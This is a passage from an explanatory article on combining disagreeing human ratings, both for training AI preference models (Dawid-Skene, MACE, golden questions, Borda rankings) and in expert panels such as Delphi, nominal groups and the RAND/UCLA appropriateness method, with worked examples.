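The probability of "yes" is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.80, although the majority said no. It would take six of the 60% raters to outweigh the one 90% rater. The result also depends on how common each label is. If only one reply in ten is unsafe, the probability of "yes" given the same three answers is 0.31.

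In the next maximization step, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others. A rater's estimated accuracy therefore depends on agreement with other raters, especially those the model already estimates to be accurate. This works if raters' errors are independent given the true label. If most raters are biased toward long answers, those raters will look the most accurate.

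In Kohli's results, Dawid-Skene gained little over majority vote when errors were shared. Across three sets of sentence tasks, Dawid-Skene scored 70.7%, 77.6% and 89.5%, while majority vote scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%. Both scored 92.7% on a set of preference pairs.

### How many labels the estimates need

With only two raters, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone who is more accurate. Suppose the two true labels are equally common and the raters agree on 74% of items. They could be 90% and 80% accurate (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74), or one could be perfect and the other right 74% of the time. A third rater adds two more agreement rates. In principle, the three rates are enough to work out all three accuracies if every rater is better than chance.

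A dataset with two raters per item can still be informative if each person labels many items alongside many different partners. When a rater has few partners, estimates of that rater's reliability are easily distorted. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a good rater who shares items with five other people. If three of them are very unreliable, the good rater will look unreliable too.

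More possible answers also require more data. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) explains that with L possible labels, each rater's matrix contains L(L − 1) numbers to estimate, and that the model often overfits small datasets. A choice between A, B and a tie therefore requires estimating six numbers per rater.

Real feedback data can fall well short of this. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about whether AI agents reveal private information, 599 people made 3,516 comparisons. That is about six each, too few to reveal much about a person's error rates. The median training item had two raters.

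Researchers can compensate by supplying some correct answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to labels from just two AI classifiers. The study used 400 human labels to set the model's starting values and added a prior assumption that the classifiers were usually right. The result therefore depends heavily on those 400 labels.

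### Difficult items and careless raters

Dawid-Skene has no measure of how hard an item is. GLAD, a model from 2009, gives each rater an ability and each item a difficulty:

P(rater is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability / difficulty))

In GLAD, even a capable rater's chance of being right falls towards 50% as an item gets harder, so an unusual answer on a hard item lowers that rater's score only slightly. But GLAD assumes symmetric errors, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, so it cannot describe the lenient safety rater above. According to *GPM* (2020), studies that compared the two generally found Dawid-Skene more reliable than GLAD.

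MACE, from 2013, is designed to handle raters who click through without reading. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the correct label or is "spamming", which means answering from personal habit, such as always choosing "safe". The model estimates how often each rater spams and what their habit is. As a deliberate simplification, it treats every label that differs from the true one as spam.

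### Reliability estimates in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Dawid-Skene labels produce a better chatbot. The study used 10,461 response pairs from MultiPref, judged by 227 people, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. For each pair, the Dawid-Skene model estimated whether the true label was a preference for A, a preference for B or a tie.

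The researchers then removed every pair the model labeled a tie from the training data, because training needs a winner and a loser. They also gave more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agreed. Before a final rescaling, a pair's weight was 1 if everyone who chose a side chose the same one, 0.19 if equally reliable raters split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly.

They compared the reliability method with training on labels that counted every rater equally, using three training methods and two small open models from 2024. An AI judge compared the resulting chatbots' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and the harder Arena-Hard. The reliability method scored higher than equal votes in 32 of 36 comparisons and lower in four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from SimPO, a training method that was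 unstable on HelpSteer2. With equal votes, SimPO cut one model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% before preference training to 6.1%. With the reliability method, the score fell only to 26.1%.

Results for direct preference optimization on MultiPref show where the gains came from. The scores are the percentage of comparisons the chatbot won, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for answer length.

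| Training data for Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Equal votes | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, more weight on agreed pairs | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Equal votes, raters' own low-confidence answers removed | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Dawid-Skene labels | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Dawid-Skene labels, more weight on agreed pairs | 38.3 | 46.6 |

The Dawid-Skene labels account for most of the improvement, but some of that gain may come from training on fewer contested pairs rather than from better labels. The share of pairs removed as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues argue against this explanation because filtering on raters' own confidence gave weaker results. That filter removed only about 4% of individual answers, however, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer dropped an equal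 number of contested pairs by counting votes.

The reliability scores also have problems. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated whoever was listed first for each item as one rater, whoever was listed second as another, and so on. In MultiPref, most people with very low scores had labelled very few pairs.

### How a consistent minority comes to look unreliable

Dawid-Skene can produce wrong estimates with high confidence when raters simply have different standards. Suppose five careful people judge 100 pairs of answers. On 50 pairs, one answer is plainly wrong and everyone chooses the other. On the remaining 50, both answers are sound, but three people always choose the shorter one and two always choose the longer one.

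For simplicity, each rater has a single accuracy, and the two possible labels are equally common. The first maximization step starts from the vote shares and estimates an accuracy of 80% for the three raters and 70% for the other two. The expectation step then raises the probability that the shorter answer is truly better from 0.60 to 0.92. After another round, the estimated accuracies are 96% and 54%, and the probability is above 0.999. The accuracy estimates settle at 100% and 50%.

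The model now gives the two people who like detail the same score as someone flipping coins. It therefore gives their labels no weight, even on the pairs with a plainly wrong answer, where they were right every time. It also assigns near-certain labels to the contested pairs, although the raters split 60/40 on them. Removing predicted ties would not help, because the model doesn't predict ties for these pairs. The agreement weights that Huang and colleagues added would reduce the effect on training, but the label would still favour the short answer.

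Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a true preference exists. They describe this hidden preference as a statistical summary of diverse judgments and say they do not mean to force a single objectively correct answer. This describes the estimate reasonably well, but training still teaches the chatbot to favour the winning answer. The win rates cannot show whether this made the chatbot worse for people who wanted the other answer.

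Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well such scores separate careless raters from dissenters. They used two datasets that kept the answers of people whom earlier quality checks had flagged as spammers: DICES, with 19 spammers among 123 raters, and a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. They ranked the raters by MACE, by average kappa with the other raters, and by CrowdTruth, another score based largely on agreement, then removed the lowest-ranked.

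On DICES, MACE and kappa classified raters more accurately than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2–4%. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. As the researchers removed more people, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5%.

The scores worked poorly partly because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks the most common answer will often agree with the majority, and may score better than a careful person with an unusual view. The 5% figure is a rough guide because the quality checks that identified the spammers may have been wrong about some people, and only two datasets had the necessary records.

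### Test questions with known answers

To look for carelessness without penalizing dissent, a developer can mix in test questions with known answers, also called golden questions. The creators of the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments used ten of them, according to *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019).

Suppose raters must get at least eight of ten two-choice questions right to pass. A careful rater who is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, and someone who guesses every answer has a 5% chance. But a rater who reads carefully half the time and guesses otherwise has a 45% chance. With 50 questions and the same 80% pass mark, that rater's chance falls to about 15%.

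Checking raters against an expert requires questions whose answers are nearly certain. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference data typically has no "true label", which makes this kind of check inefficient. If the public splits 60/40 on a pair, a careful rater and an expert drawn from that public will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. If the public splits 95/5, they will agree 90.5% of the time.

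Test questions should also look like ordinary items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues used the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets, the model matched the human choice for over 90% of the 10% of pairs it was most confident about. In an experiment with 90 online raters, these questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

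Choosing test questions this way can still fail raters for their tastes, which it was meant to avoid. If the reward model has learned to prefer long answers, some of its confident choices may be matters of taste, and a rater who prefers short answers will fail those questions. The researchers suggest that human experts review the questions before use. Even good test questions only identify raters who aren't paying attention, and can't be used to decide who is right when careful raters disagree.

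### One reward for people who want different things

A developer can skip the combined label and train a reward model on every individual comparison. This still combines the raters' views, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) analyses the result using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

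If the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any score, the scores rank responses by the Borda rule, a voting method. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, the ranking instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins.

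The two rules can disagree. Suppose a chatbot can give a short, medium or long answer about the necklace. Sixty percent of people prefer short, then medium, then long. The other 40% prefer medium, then long, then short.

| Answer | Preferred to the other two, on average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 2 |
| Medium | 70% | 1 |
| Long | 20% | 0 |

Training on all the comparisons ranks the medium answer highest, while training on the majority votes ranks the short one highest. Neither result is a mistake. The Borda rule favours answers that few people dislike, which can be a sensible compromise but can also make a chatbot bland.

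The Borda ranking also depends on which responses are in the data. If the developer adds three near-copies of the medium answer, and people choose between the copies at random, each medium answer's score falls to 58%. The short answer stays at 60% and now comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. This could easily happen because chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer then has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate.

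Real reward models also cannot give every response its own independent score, because they calculate scores from features that many responses share. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can give the lower score to a response that every rater preferred, and later work extended the result to more complex models. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

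### Models that allow several groups of raters

Defenders of latent-label models can reply that these models need not assume one truth for everyone. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a model that estimates each rater's preferences, groups raters with similar ones and gives each question a separate answer for each group. In the five-person example, such a model could identify one group that likes short answers and another that likes long ones, and treat both as reliable.

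A model can learn each rater's preferences only if the data show which rater gave which answer and each rater judges enough items to reveal a pattern. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, and the six comparisons per person in PrivacyAlign would reveal only the broadest differences. People's preferences also have to carry over from one question to another, but someone who wants short answers about gifts may want long ones about medicine.

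Learning how common each type of rater is takes less data than identifying a particular rater's type. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses can look exactly like one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons per rater, a developer can in theory work out the mix of types if preferences follow a fairly simple mathematical form.

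A developer who wants one label per item still has to choose between the groups. The 2018 study considers using the answer of either the most expert group or the largest group. It chooses the largest, on the grounds that most of its test questions were simple enough for the mainstream answer to be correct. For the necklace question, that would again mean the short answer for everyone.

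## How Delphi rounds and nominal groups work

Delphi and the nominal group technique let members revise their answers before anyone counts them, whereas majority vote and latent-label models process answers that raters gave alone.

Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force. In 1953, two of its researchers, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, began asking experts the same question several times and reporting the group's answers back to them after each round. Their paper *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes a test in which seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further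 rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. The test showed that the procedure brings experts closer to agreement, but not whether it makes their estimates more accurate, because nobody could check them.

### A Delphi study from start to finish

The organisers first choose a panel of people who know the subject, so it is not a random sample. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend 5 to 20 people with different kinds of knowledge. Shang (2023), in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, suggests 8 to 23, but reports that published panels have ranged from four members to several thousand. The evidence for any particular size is thin. Two experiments compared panels of 3 to 11 people and found no consistent difference in accuracy, but Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, point out that one of them had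 only a single panel of each size.

In the original version of Delphi, members answer an open-ended first questionnaire by writing down the issues they consider important, and the organisers turn the replies into a list of statements. Most organisers now skip this step and write the list themselves, often from published research. Members then rate each statement privately, usually from 1 to 9, and can add a comment to explain a rating.

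The second questionnaire repeats the statements and adds the feedback. Each member sees their own earlier rating, the panel's median and a selection of comments that covers the range of opinion, as McMillan, King and Tully (2016) describe in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*. Many organisers also report the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the ratings. In the version described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. Members then rate every statement again.

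The organisers stop after a preset number of rounds, usually two, or when the ratings have nearly stopped changing. Each extra round takes time, and members may drop out. In the systematic review *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets*, most rounds with a reported length lasted two to four weeks. Shang gives drop-out rates from 0% to 92% and warns that people who disagree with the group may be the ones who leave. Suppose 14 of a panel's 20 members support a statement and six oppose it. If four opponents drop out, support rises from 70% to 88% although nobody has changed their mind.

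Real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Members answer on a web page that shows the group's current answers, and they can revise their own until the survey closes. This saves the organisers weeks of collating replies, but a member who answers on the first day and never comes back will learn little from the others.

### What the rules are meant to prevent

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three drawbacks of ordinary meetings. The person who talks most has the most influence, although how much people talk correlates little with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves individual or group interests and does nothing to solve the problem. People also give in to group pressure.

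Anonymity addresses the first problem, because comments reach the other members without their author's name or rank. Controlled feedback addresses the second, because the organisers pass on only a summary of the answers and reasons. The organisers address the third by taking the median or mean of the final ratings as the panel's answer, so the panel can report a result without anybody giving in. Repetition lets members correct their first answers, and Rowe and Wright add that members can do this without losing face, since nobody else knows what they said before.

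These rules reduce social pressure but don't remove it. A rater who learns that the median is 60 knows roughly what most of the panel thinks, even without knowing who is on it. Rowe and Wright suspect that giving raters only an average as feedback encourages the conformity that Delphi was designed to avoid.

### The four stages of a nominal group

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven designed the nominal group technique for a single meeting. Suppose a developer wants to know what makes a chatbot's medical advice unsafe. McMillan and colleagues describe four stages:

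1. Silent generation. For up to 20 minutes, members write down their own ideas without talking.
2. Round robin. Each member in turn reads out one idea, and the facilitator writes it on a board word for word. Nobody discusses the ideas yet. The turns continue until there are no new ones, which can take half an hour.
3. Clarification. For up to another half hour, members explain their ideas, ask questions and merge duplicates. The facilitator should not steer them. They don't need to agree with an idea for it to stay on the list, since they can ignore it when they vote.
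4. Private vote. Each member picks a few ideas, often five, and gives five points to the most important and one to the least. The facilitator adds up the points and shows the totals to the group for discussion.

Some organisers hold a second vote after that discussion. The RAND/UCLA method, which many guideline panels use, also has panellists rate privately, meet, and then rate privately again.

| | Delphi | Nominal group |
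|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | About two hours for one question |
| Group size | Often 8 to 23, sometimes hundreds | Usually no more than seven or nine |
| Anonymity | Members don't know who gave which answer | Members speak openly but vote privately |
| Exchange of reasons | Written comments, which the organisers select | Conversation, with questions and replies |

A nominal group meeting should clear up misunderstandings better than a Delphi panel. If two raters pictured different users when they judged an answer about coffee, they could find this out in a minute by talking. In a Delphi panel, somebody would have to write it in a comment and the organisers would have to pass it on. But members of a nominal group also see who is speaking. McMillan and colleagues note that people with less power may hesitate to contradict those with more, so organisers usually hold separate meetings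 for groups such as patients and pharmacists.

Experiments comparing the two procedures show no clear winner. Rowe and Wright list two studies in which nominal groups were more accurate, one in which Delphi was, and three with no notable difference. They suggest that the most eloquent members may have too much influence once people start talking. With accuracy about equal, they prefer Delphi because it costs less and nobody has to travel.

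### When a panel counts as having agreed

A panel needs a consensus rule to decide whether it has agreed. The simplest is a percentage threshold, such as at least 70% of members rating a statement 7 or higher out of 9. Some panels also limit dissent. Under the "70/15" rule, at least 70% must rate a statement as important and fewer than 15% as unimportant. Other rules use the median, or require the middle half of the ratings to lie within a couple of points of each other.

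The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose seven out of ten people rate a statement 8 and the other three rate it 2.

| Consensus rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 70% rate it 7–9 | Consensus |
| At least 70% rate it 7–9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1–3 | No consensus |
| Median of at least 7, and fewer than a third rate it 1–3 | Consensus |
| Middle half of the ratings within two points | No consensus |

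Organisers who choose the consensus rule after seeing the ratings could report whichever result they prefer. McMillan and colleagues write that most Delphi researchers set a numerical level for consensus in advance, but that this practice is poorly documented for nominal groups. Readers often can't tell from published reports whether the rule was set in advance. *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice*, a 2022 study protocol, says that poor reporting, such as unclear definitions of consensus, can undermine confidence in this kind of research.

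The project's checklist, published in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024), asks researchers to state their definition of consensus and explain why they chose it. It also asks them to report the purpose of each round or meeting, whether members could or had to explain their answers, and whether statements that had already passed were voted on again. The companion guide, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024), says researchers should report a level of agreement set beforehand and whether dissent could block consensus.

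ACCORD covers only reporting, so it does not prescribe an agreement threshold, and a panel with a badly chosen rule can still comply by describing it fully. Logullo and colleagues argue that a panel on infection control in surgery may need more agreement than one setting research priorities, because a mistake would do more immediate harm. Unanimity is also harder to reach in a larger panel. If each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a statement, a panel of five will unanimously support it 59% of the time, and a panel of 95 will do so about once in 22,000 attempts.

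Stability is a separate test from agreement. Ratings are stable when another round would hardly change them, even if panel members remain far apart. Organisers can check for stability by keeping statements in the questionnaire after they have passed. They should look at individual ratings as well as the median, because the median does not change if as many people move up past it as move down.

Rowe and Wright advise against further rounds when members have fundamental reasons for their different answers. In feedback data, this would apply to raters with different standards. If a panel splits 60/40 between the short and long answers about the necklace, and the split survives two exchanges of reasons, the stable disagreement is a finding. Shang describes a variant called policy Delphi as a way to explore the reasons for disagreement when the organisers don't need a consensus.

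### One round, worked through

Suppose five raters score how harmful a chatbot's reply is, from 0 to 100. Their first ratings are 40, 55, 60, 65 and 90. The organiser tells them that the median is 60 and that the middle half of the ratings runs from 55 to 65. In the second round, they give 58, 60, 60, 62 and 88.

The gap between the highest and lowest ratings has fallen from 50 points to 30, and the standard deviation from about 16 to 11. The median is still 60. If 60 is about right, little harm has been done. But suppose the reply recommends two medicines that are dangerous together, only the fifth rater noticed this, and the right score is 90. The raters would then agree more closely than before, but their median would still be 30 points too low.

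Dalkey explained why this happens. If every member moves to the median, they all agree and the median does not change. It can change only if somebody crosses it. In this example, however, the mean rises from 62 to 65.6 because the lowest rater moved up by 18 points and the highest came down by only two.

The summary also conveyed little of what the panel knew. The other four members couldn't tell from a median of 60 and quartiles of 55 and 65 that anyone had given a 90, or why. A comment about the two medicines would have been far more useful to them.

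### Whether repeated rounds improve accuracy

Dalkey tested Delphi on university students, using questions with answers the researchers could look up, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, the students saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. The group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time.

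The improvement was small compared with the convergence. In the first round, groups with a narrow spread of answers tended to be more accurate. After feedback, the same spread was associated with a larger error, so Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. Agreement after a Delphi round is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same level of agreement among people who haven't seen one another's answers. The same caution applies to a kappa calculated from a panel's final ratings.

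Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with averaging independent answers, including the panel's own first-round answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and tied in two. But only five of the 12 found a significant gain over the rounds, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In each of the other seven, Delphi either did better more often than not, did better by a margin that could be chance, or did better only under some conditions. One of these seven found that panels improved their estimates of when an event would happen but not of whether it would.

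Some of the gain from a Delphi round may come from thinking about the question twice. Rowe and Wright cite experiments in which control groups answered again without any feedback, and in which feedback added nothing or made the answers worse. Raters of AI responses often change their own choices when asked again, and asking them again is much cheaper than running a panel. A developer can measure what a Delphi round adds by comparing it with having the same raters judge the same responses again on their own.

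Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one. Two more studies found a tie, and in another the better method depended on the task. Dalkey's own comparison was tiny, with two groups of five answering 20 questions. The anonymous Delphi procedure was more accurate on 13 of them, but coin flips would produce a split at least that lopsided about a quarter of the time. Dalkey also reports a stronger result from Campbell, whose participants forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi was more accurate on 13 and the participants' usual methods on two. When Campbell then had the Delphi groups meet and discuss some of the forecasts, seven of nine got worse.

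Expertise also seems to affect whether the rounds improve accuracy. In a 1971 study, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. People who know little about a subject have no good reason to stick to their first answer, so they drift towards an average of guesses. Hired raters judging specialist answers may do the same.

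The most severe criticism came from Sackman at RAND, whose *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and proposed replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright defend the method, but they acknowledge in their 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original. Most experiments used students and gave them only averages as feedback, so they may underestimate what experts could achieve by exchanging reasons. For the same reason, the experiments' mostly favourable results are weak evidence of how a full Delphi study with experts would perform. This evidence supports at most a modest gain in accuracy on factual questions.

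### Feedback with reasons

Rowe and Wright tested the value of sharing reasons in a 1996 experiment with three conditions. Some participants made their forecasts again without feedback, some first saw the group's mean and median, and some first saw other people's reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other participants made larger changes, which tended not to bring them closer to the truth.

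Dalkey had found no such benefit. In Dalkey's experiment, students whose answers lay outside the middle half wrote down their reasons, and the organisers sent the whole group a summary of these with the median and quartiles. This group improved no more than a control group that received only the figures.

The two results may be compatible. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few reasons that would help anyone else, while a forecaster may know something the others have missed. Dalkey also collected reasons only from people with outlying answers. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, since people can reach the same answer for different reasons.

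For feedback data, reasons should help most when one rater has noticed something the others can check, such as the dangerous pair of medicines. They are less likely to settle a matter of taste, because a rater who prefers short answers can explain that preference without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

Organisers also have to decide whose answers to show panellists. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who use Delphi to choose the outcomes that clinical trials should measure, warns that a pooled summary hides differences between patients and professionals. With pooling, the panel's result also depends on how many members come from each group. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2015), in *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys*, randomly assigned patients and health professionals to see either their own group's ratings or both groups'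 ratings, shown separately. The type of feedback made no difference to how often people changed a rating or by how much. Showing both groups' ratings separately at least lets everyone see where the groups differ.

### Who changes their rating

In Dalkey's experiments, distance from the median was the best predictor of whether students changed their answers. Those whose first answers were further from the median were more likely to change them, and made larger changes. Distance from the true answer had a much weaker effect. Students who kept their first answers tended to be close to the median, and were more accurate at the start than those who changed theirs.

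This suggests how a round can improve the average. Suppose the right score is 90, two well-informed raters give 80 and three others give 50, so the mean is 62. If the well-informed raters keep their scores and the others move to 62, the new mean is 69.2. The gain depends on the well-informed raters being the ones who don't move. If the right score is 50 and the two raters at 80 are just stubborn, the same movement takes the mean further from the right score.

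Bolger and colleagues tested what makes people change their forecasts. They recruited 252 people online, who each made ten short-term forecasts by answering "yes" or "no" with a reason. Participants then saw between 6 and 18 answers from earlier participants, with reasons, and could revise their own. Two thirds of the answers shown always contradicted the participant's own. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to change their forecast, but initial confidence made no detectable difference. To the extent that confidence reflects knowledge, the finding on confidence weakens the hope that uncertain people will change their answers and knowledgeable people will keep theirs.

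The number of answers participants saw had no effect on how much their accuracy improved. That doesn't settle how large a panel should be, because the larger sets of answers showed participants more people who disagreed with them but mostly repeated the same few reasons. Participants also always faced an opposing majority, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when most of the panel agrees with them.

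When raters disagree because they hold different standards, there may be no better-informed member for the others to follow. If some raters prefer short answers and others long ones, the final average will lean towards whichever side is less willing to change its ratings. A later review by Wright and Rowe, *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, concludes that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate in varied groups that protect the minority view.

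### The crowd classification problem

Most of the evidence for Delphi concerns numerical estimates, but much feedback data consists of choices between two options. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that exchanging opinions affects the two kinds of answer differently. Estimates can converge on an intermediate value, but a choice between two options has none, so as people converge, one side grows at the expense of the other, usually the one that was already larger.

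The researchers had groups of 20 people answer factual questions with two options, see how the others had voted, and vote again. The share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups that began with a correct majority and fell by an average of 6.3 points in the 26 that began with a wrong one. One group went from 53% wrong to 74% wrong, which would have looked like a clear result to anyone who saw only the final vote.

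This happened even though people who started with a wrong answer changed it more often (21%) than people who started with the right one (13%). When the majority is wrong, the people with the right answer see most others disagreeing with them. Suppose 12 of 20 people are wrong, and that people in the minority switch 30% of the time and people in the majority 5%. On average, 2.4 people will switch to the wrong answer and 0.6 to the right one, leaving about 14 people wrong.

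Exchanging numerical estimates before the vote doesn't reliably prevent this. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their average estimate was 435, and 74% of the estimates were below 600. After they had seen one another's estimates, the average rose to 466, but 84% of the estimates were below 600. A vote on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories would therefore have produced a larger majority for the wrong answer, even though the average had become more accurate. The average was still below 600 and would have given the same wrong answer, but its rise was a reason to doubt that answer, while the larger majority would have made it seem more certain.

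The five harm ratings show the same effect. Suppose the developer labels a reply harmful if it scores 65 or more, and the right score is 90. In the first round, two of the five raters give the reply at least 65. In the second, only one does, because the rater who gave 65 has moved down to 62. The mean rises from 62 to 65.6, so a label based on the mean changes from wrong to right, even though the majority for the wrong label grows from three to four.

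Becker and colleagues' model predicts that the majority will grow unless the cutoff lies between the group's first median and its final mean. The five raters' cutoff does lie there, so the prediction does not apply to them. The model also assumes that people move towards the mean, whereas these raters moved towards the median they had been shown. Across three older sets of experiments, the model correctly predicted between 76% and 84% of the outcomes. Participants in one set could also discuss their estimates by text chat, so conversation does not necessarily solve the problem. Becker and colleagues accept that a minority with a convincing argument can win over a majority, but expect this to be the exception.

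They advise collecting votes independently if the decision has to be a vote. If members have to communicate first, they can share facts but not their verdicts. For the five raters, the organiser would pass on the warning about the two medicines but leave out the median, the quartiles and everyone's scores.

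## How guideline panels turn ratings into recommendations

Guideline panels, which recommend practices under written rules, usually review the evidence before rating anything, and they follow a fixed procedure to turn ratings into recommendations. One of the most thoroughly studied procedures is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to measure how often doctors operated unnecessarily or failed to operate on patients who needed it. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the panel extends the trial results to the rest.

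### The RAND/UCLA method step by step

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how to run a panel. The organisers first review the research on a procedure, which takes at least six months of work if no earlier review exists. Where randomised trials are missing, they include weaker studies, and they tell the panel what type of study each result comes from.

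Doctors and researchers write a list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient by symptoms, history and test results. One describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and a low to moderate surgical risk. Patients who fit a scenario should be similar enough for the same advice to suit them all. Lists run from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000, and many scenarios rarely occur. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, researchers needed only 259 of 2,894 scenarios to classify 1,020 real operations.

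The panel has 7 to 15 members, traditionally nine. Each member reads the review at home and rates every scenario from 1 to 9. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the opposite. A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the member can't tell. Members ignore cost, and they assume an average patient, an average doctor and an average hospital.

The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member has a sheet showing their own ratings beside the spread of the whole panel's, and they mostly discuss the scenarios they disagreed on. Sometimes members find that they had pictured different patients, and they can then split the scenario. In one of the manual's examples, the list grouped patients with negative stress tests and patients with inconclusive ones, and the panel separated them because members thought differently about the two groups.

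After the discussion, everyone rates the scenarios again, individually. Nobody has to agree. Fitch and colleagues explain that the two rounds are meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding. The organisers then classify each scenario:

- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.
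- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.

"Appropriate" means only that the procedure is worth doing. Some panels then rate the appropriate scenarios for necessity. A procedure is necessary if it has a reasonable chance of producing more than a small benefit, and if failing to offer it would be improper care.

### What counts as disagreement

Suppose nine members rate a scenario 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7 and six of the nine favour the procedure, so a majority vote would call it appropriate. Under the classic rule for nine members, a panel disagrees if at least three members rate the scenario from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9. This panel meets both conditions, so the scenario is classified as "uncertain".

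RAND's researchers tried several definitions of disagreement before settling on that one, and a Spanish group later proposed a replacement called IPRAS (interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry). It measures the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a threshold:

threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the range's midpoint from 5)

The nine ratings have a 30th percentile of 4.6 and a 70th percentile of 8, so the range between them is 3.4 and its midpoint is 6.3. The threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.3 = 4.3. Since 3.4 is below 4.3, the panel does not count as disagreeing, and the verdict becomes "appropriate".

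| Test for disagreement | Verdict on the nine ratings |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | Appropriate |
| Early strict rule: at least one 1 and one 9 | Appropriate |
| Early relaxed rule: at least one rating in 1–3 and one in 7–9 | Uncertain |
| Classic rule: at least three in 1–3 and three in 7–9 | Uncertain |
| IPRAS | Appropriate |

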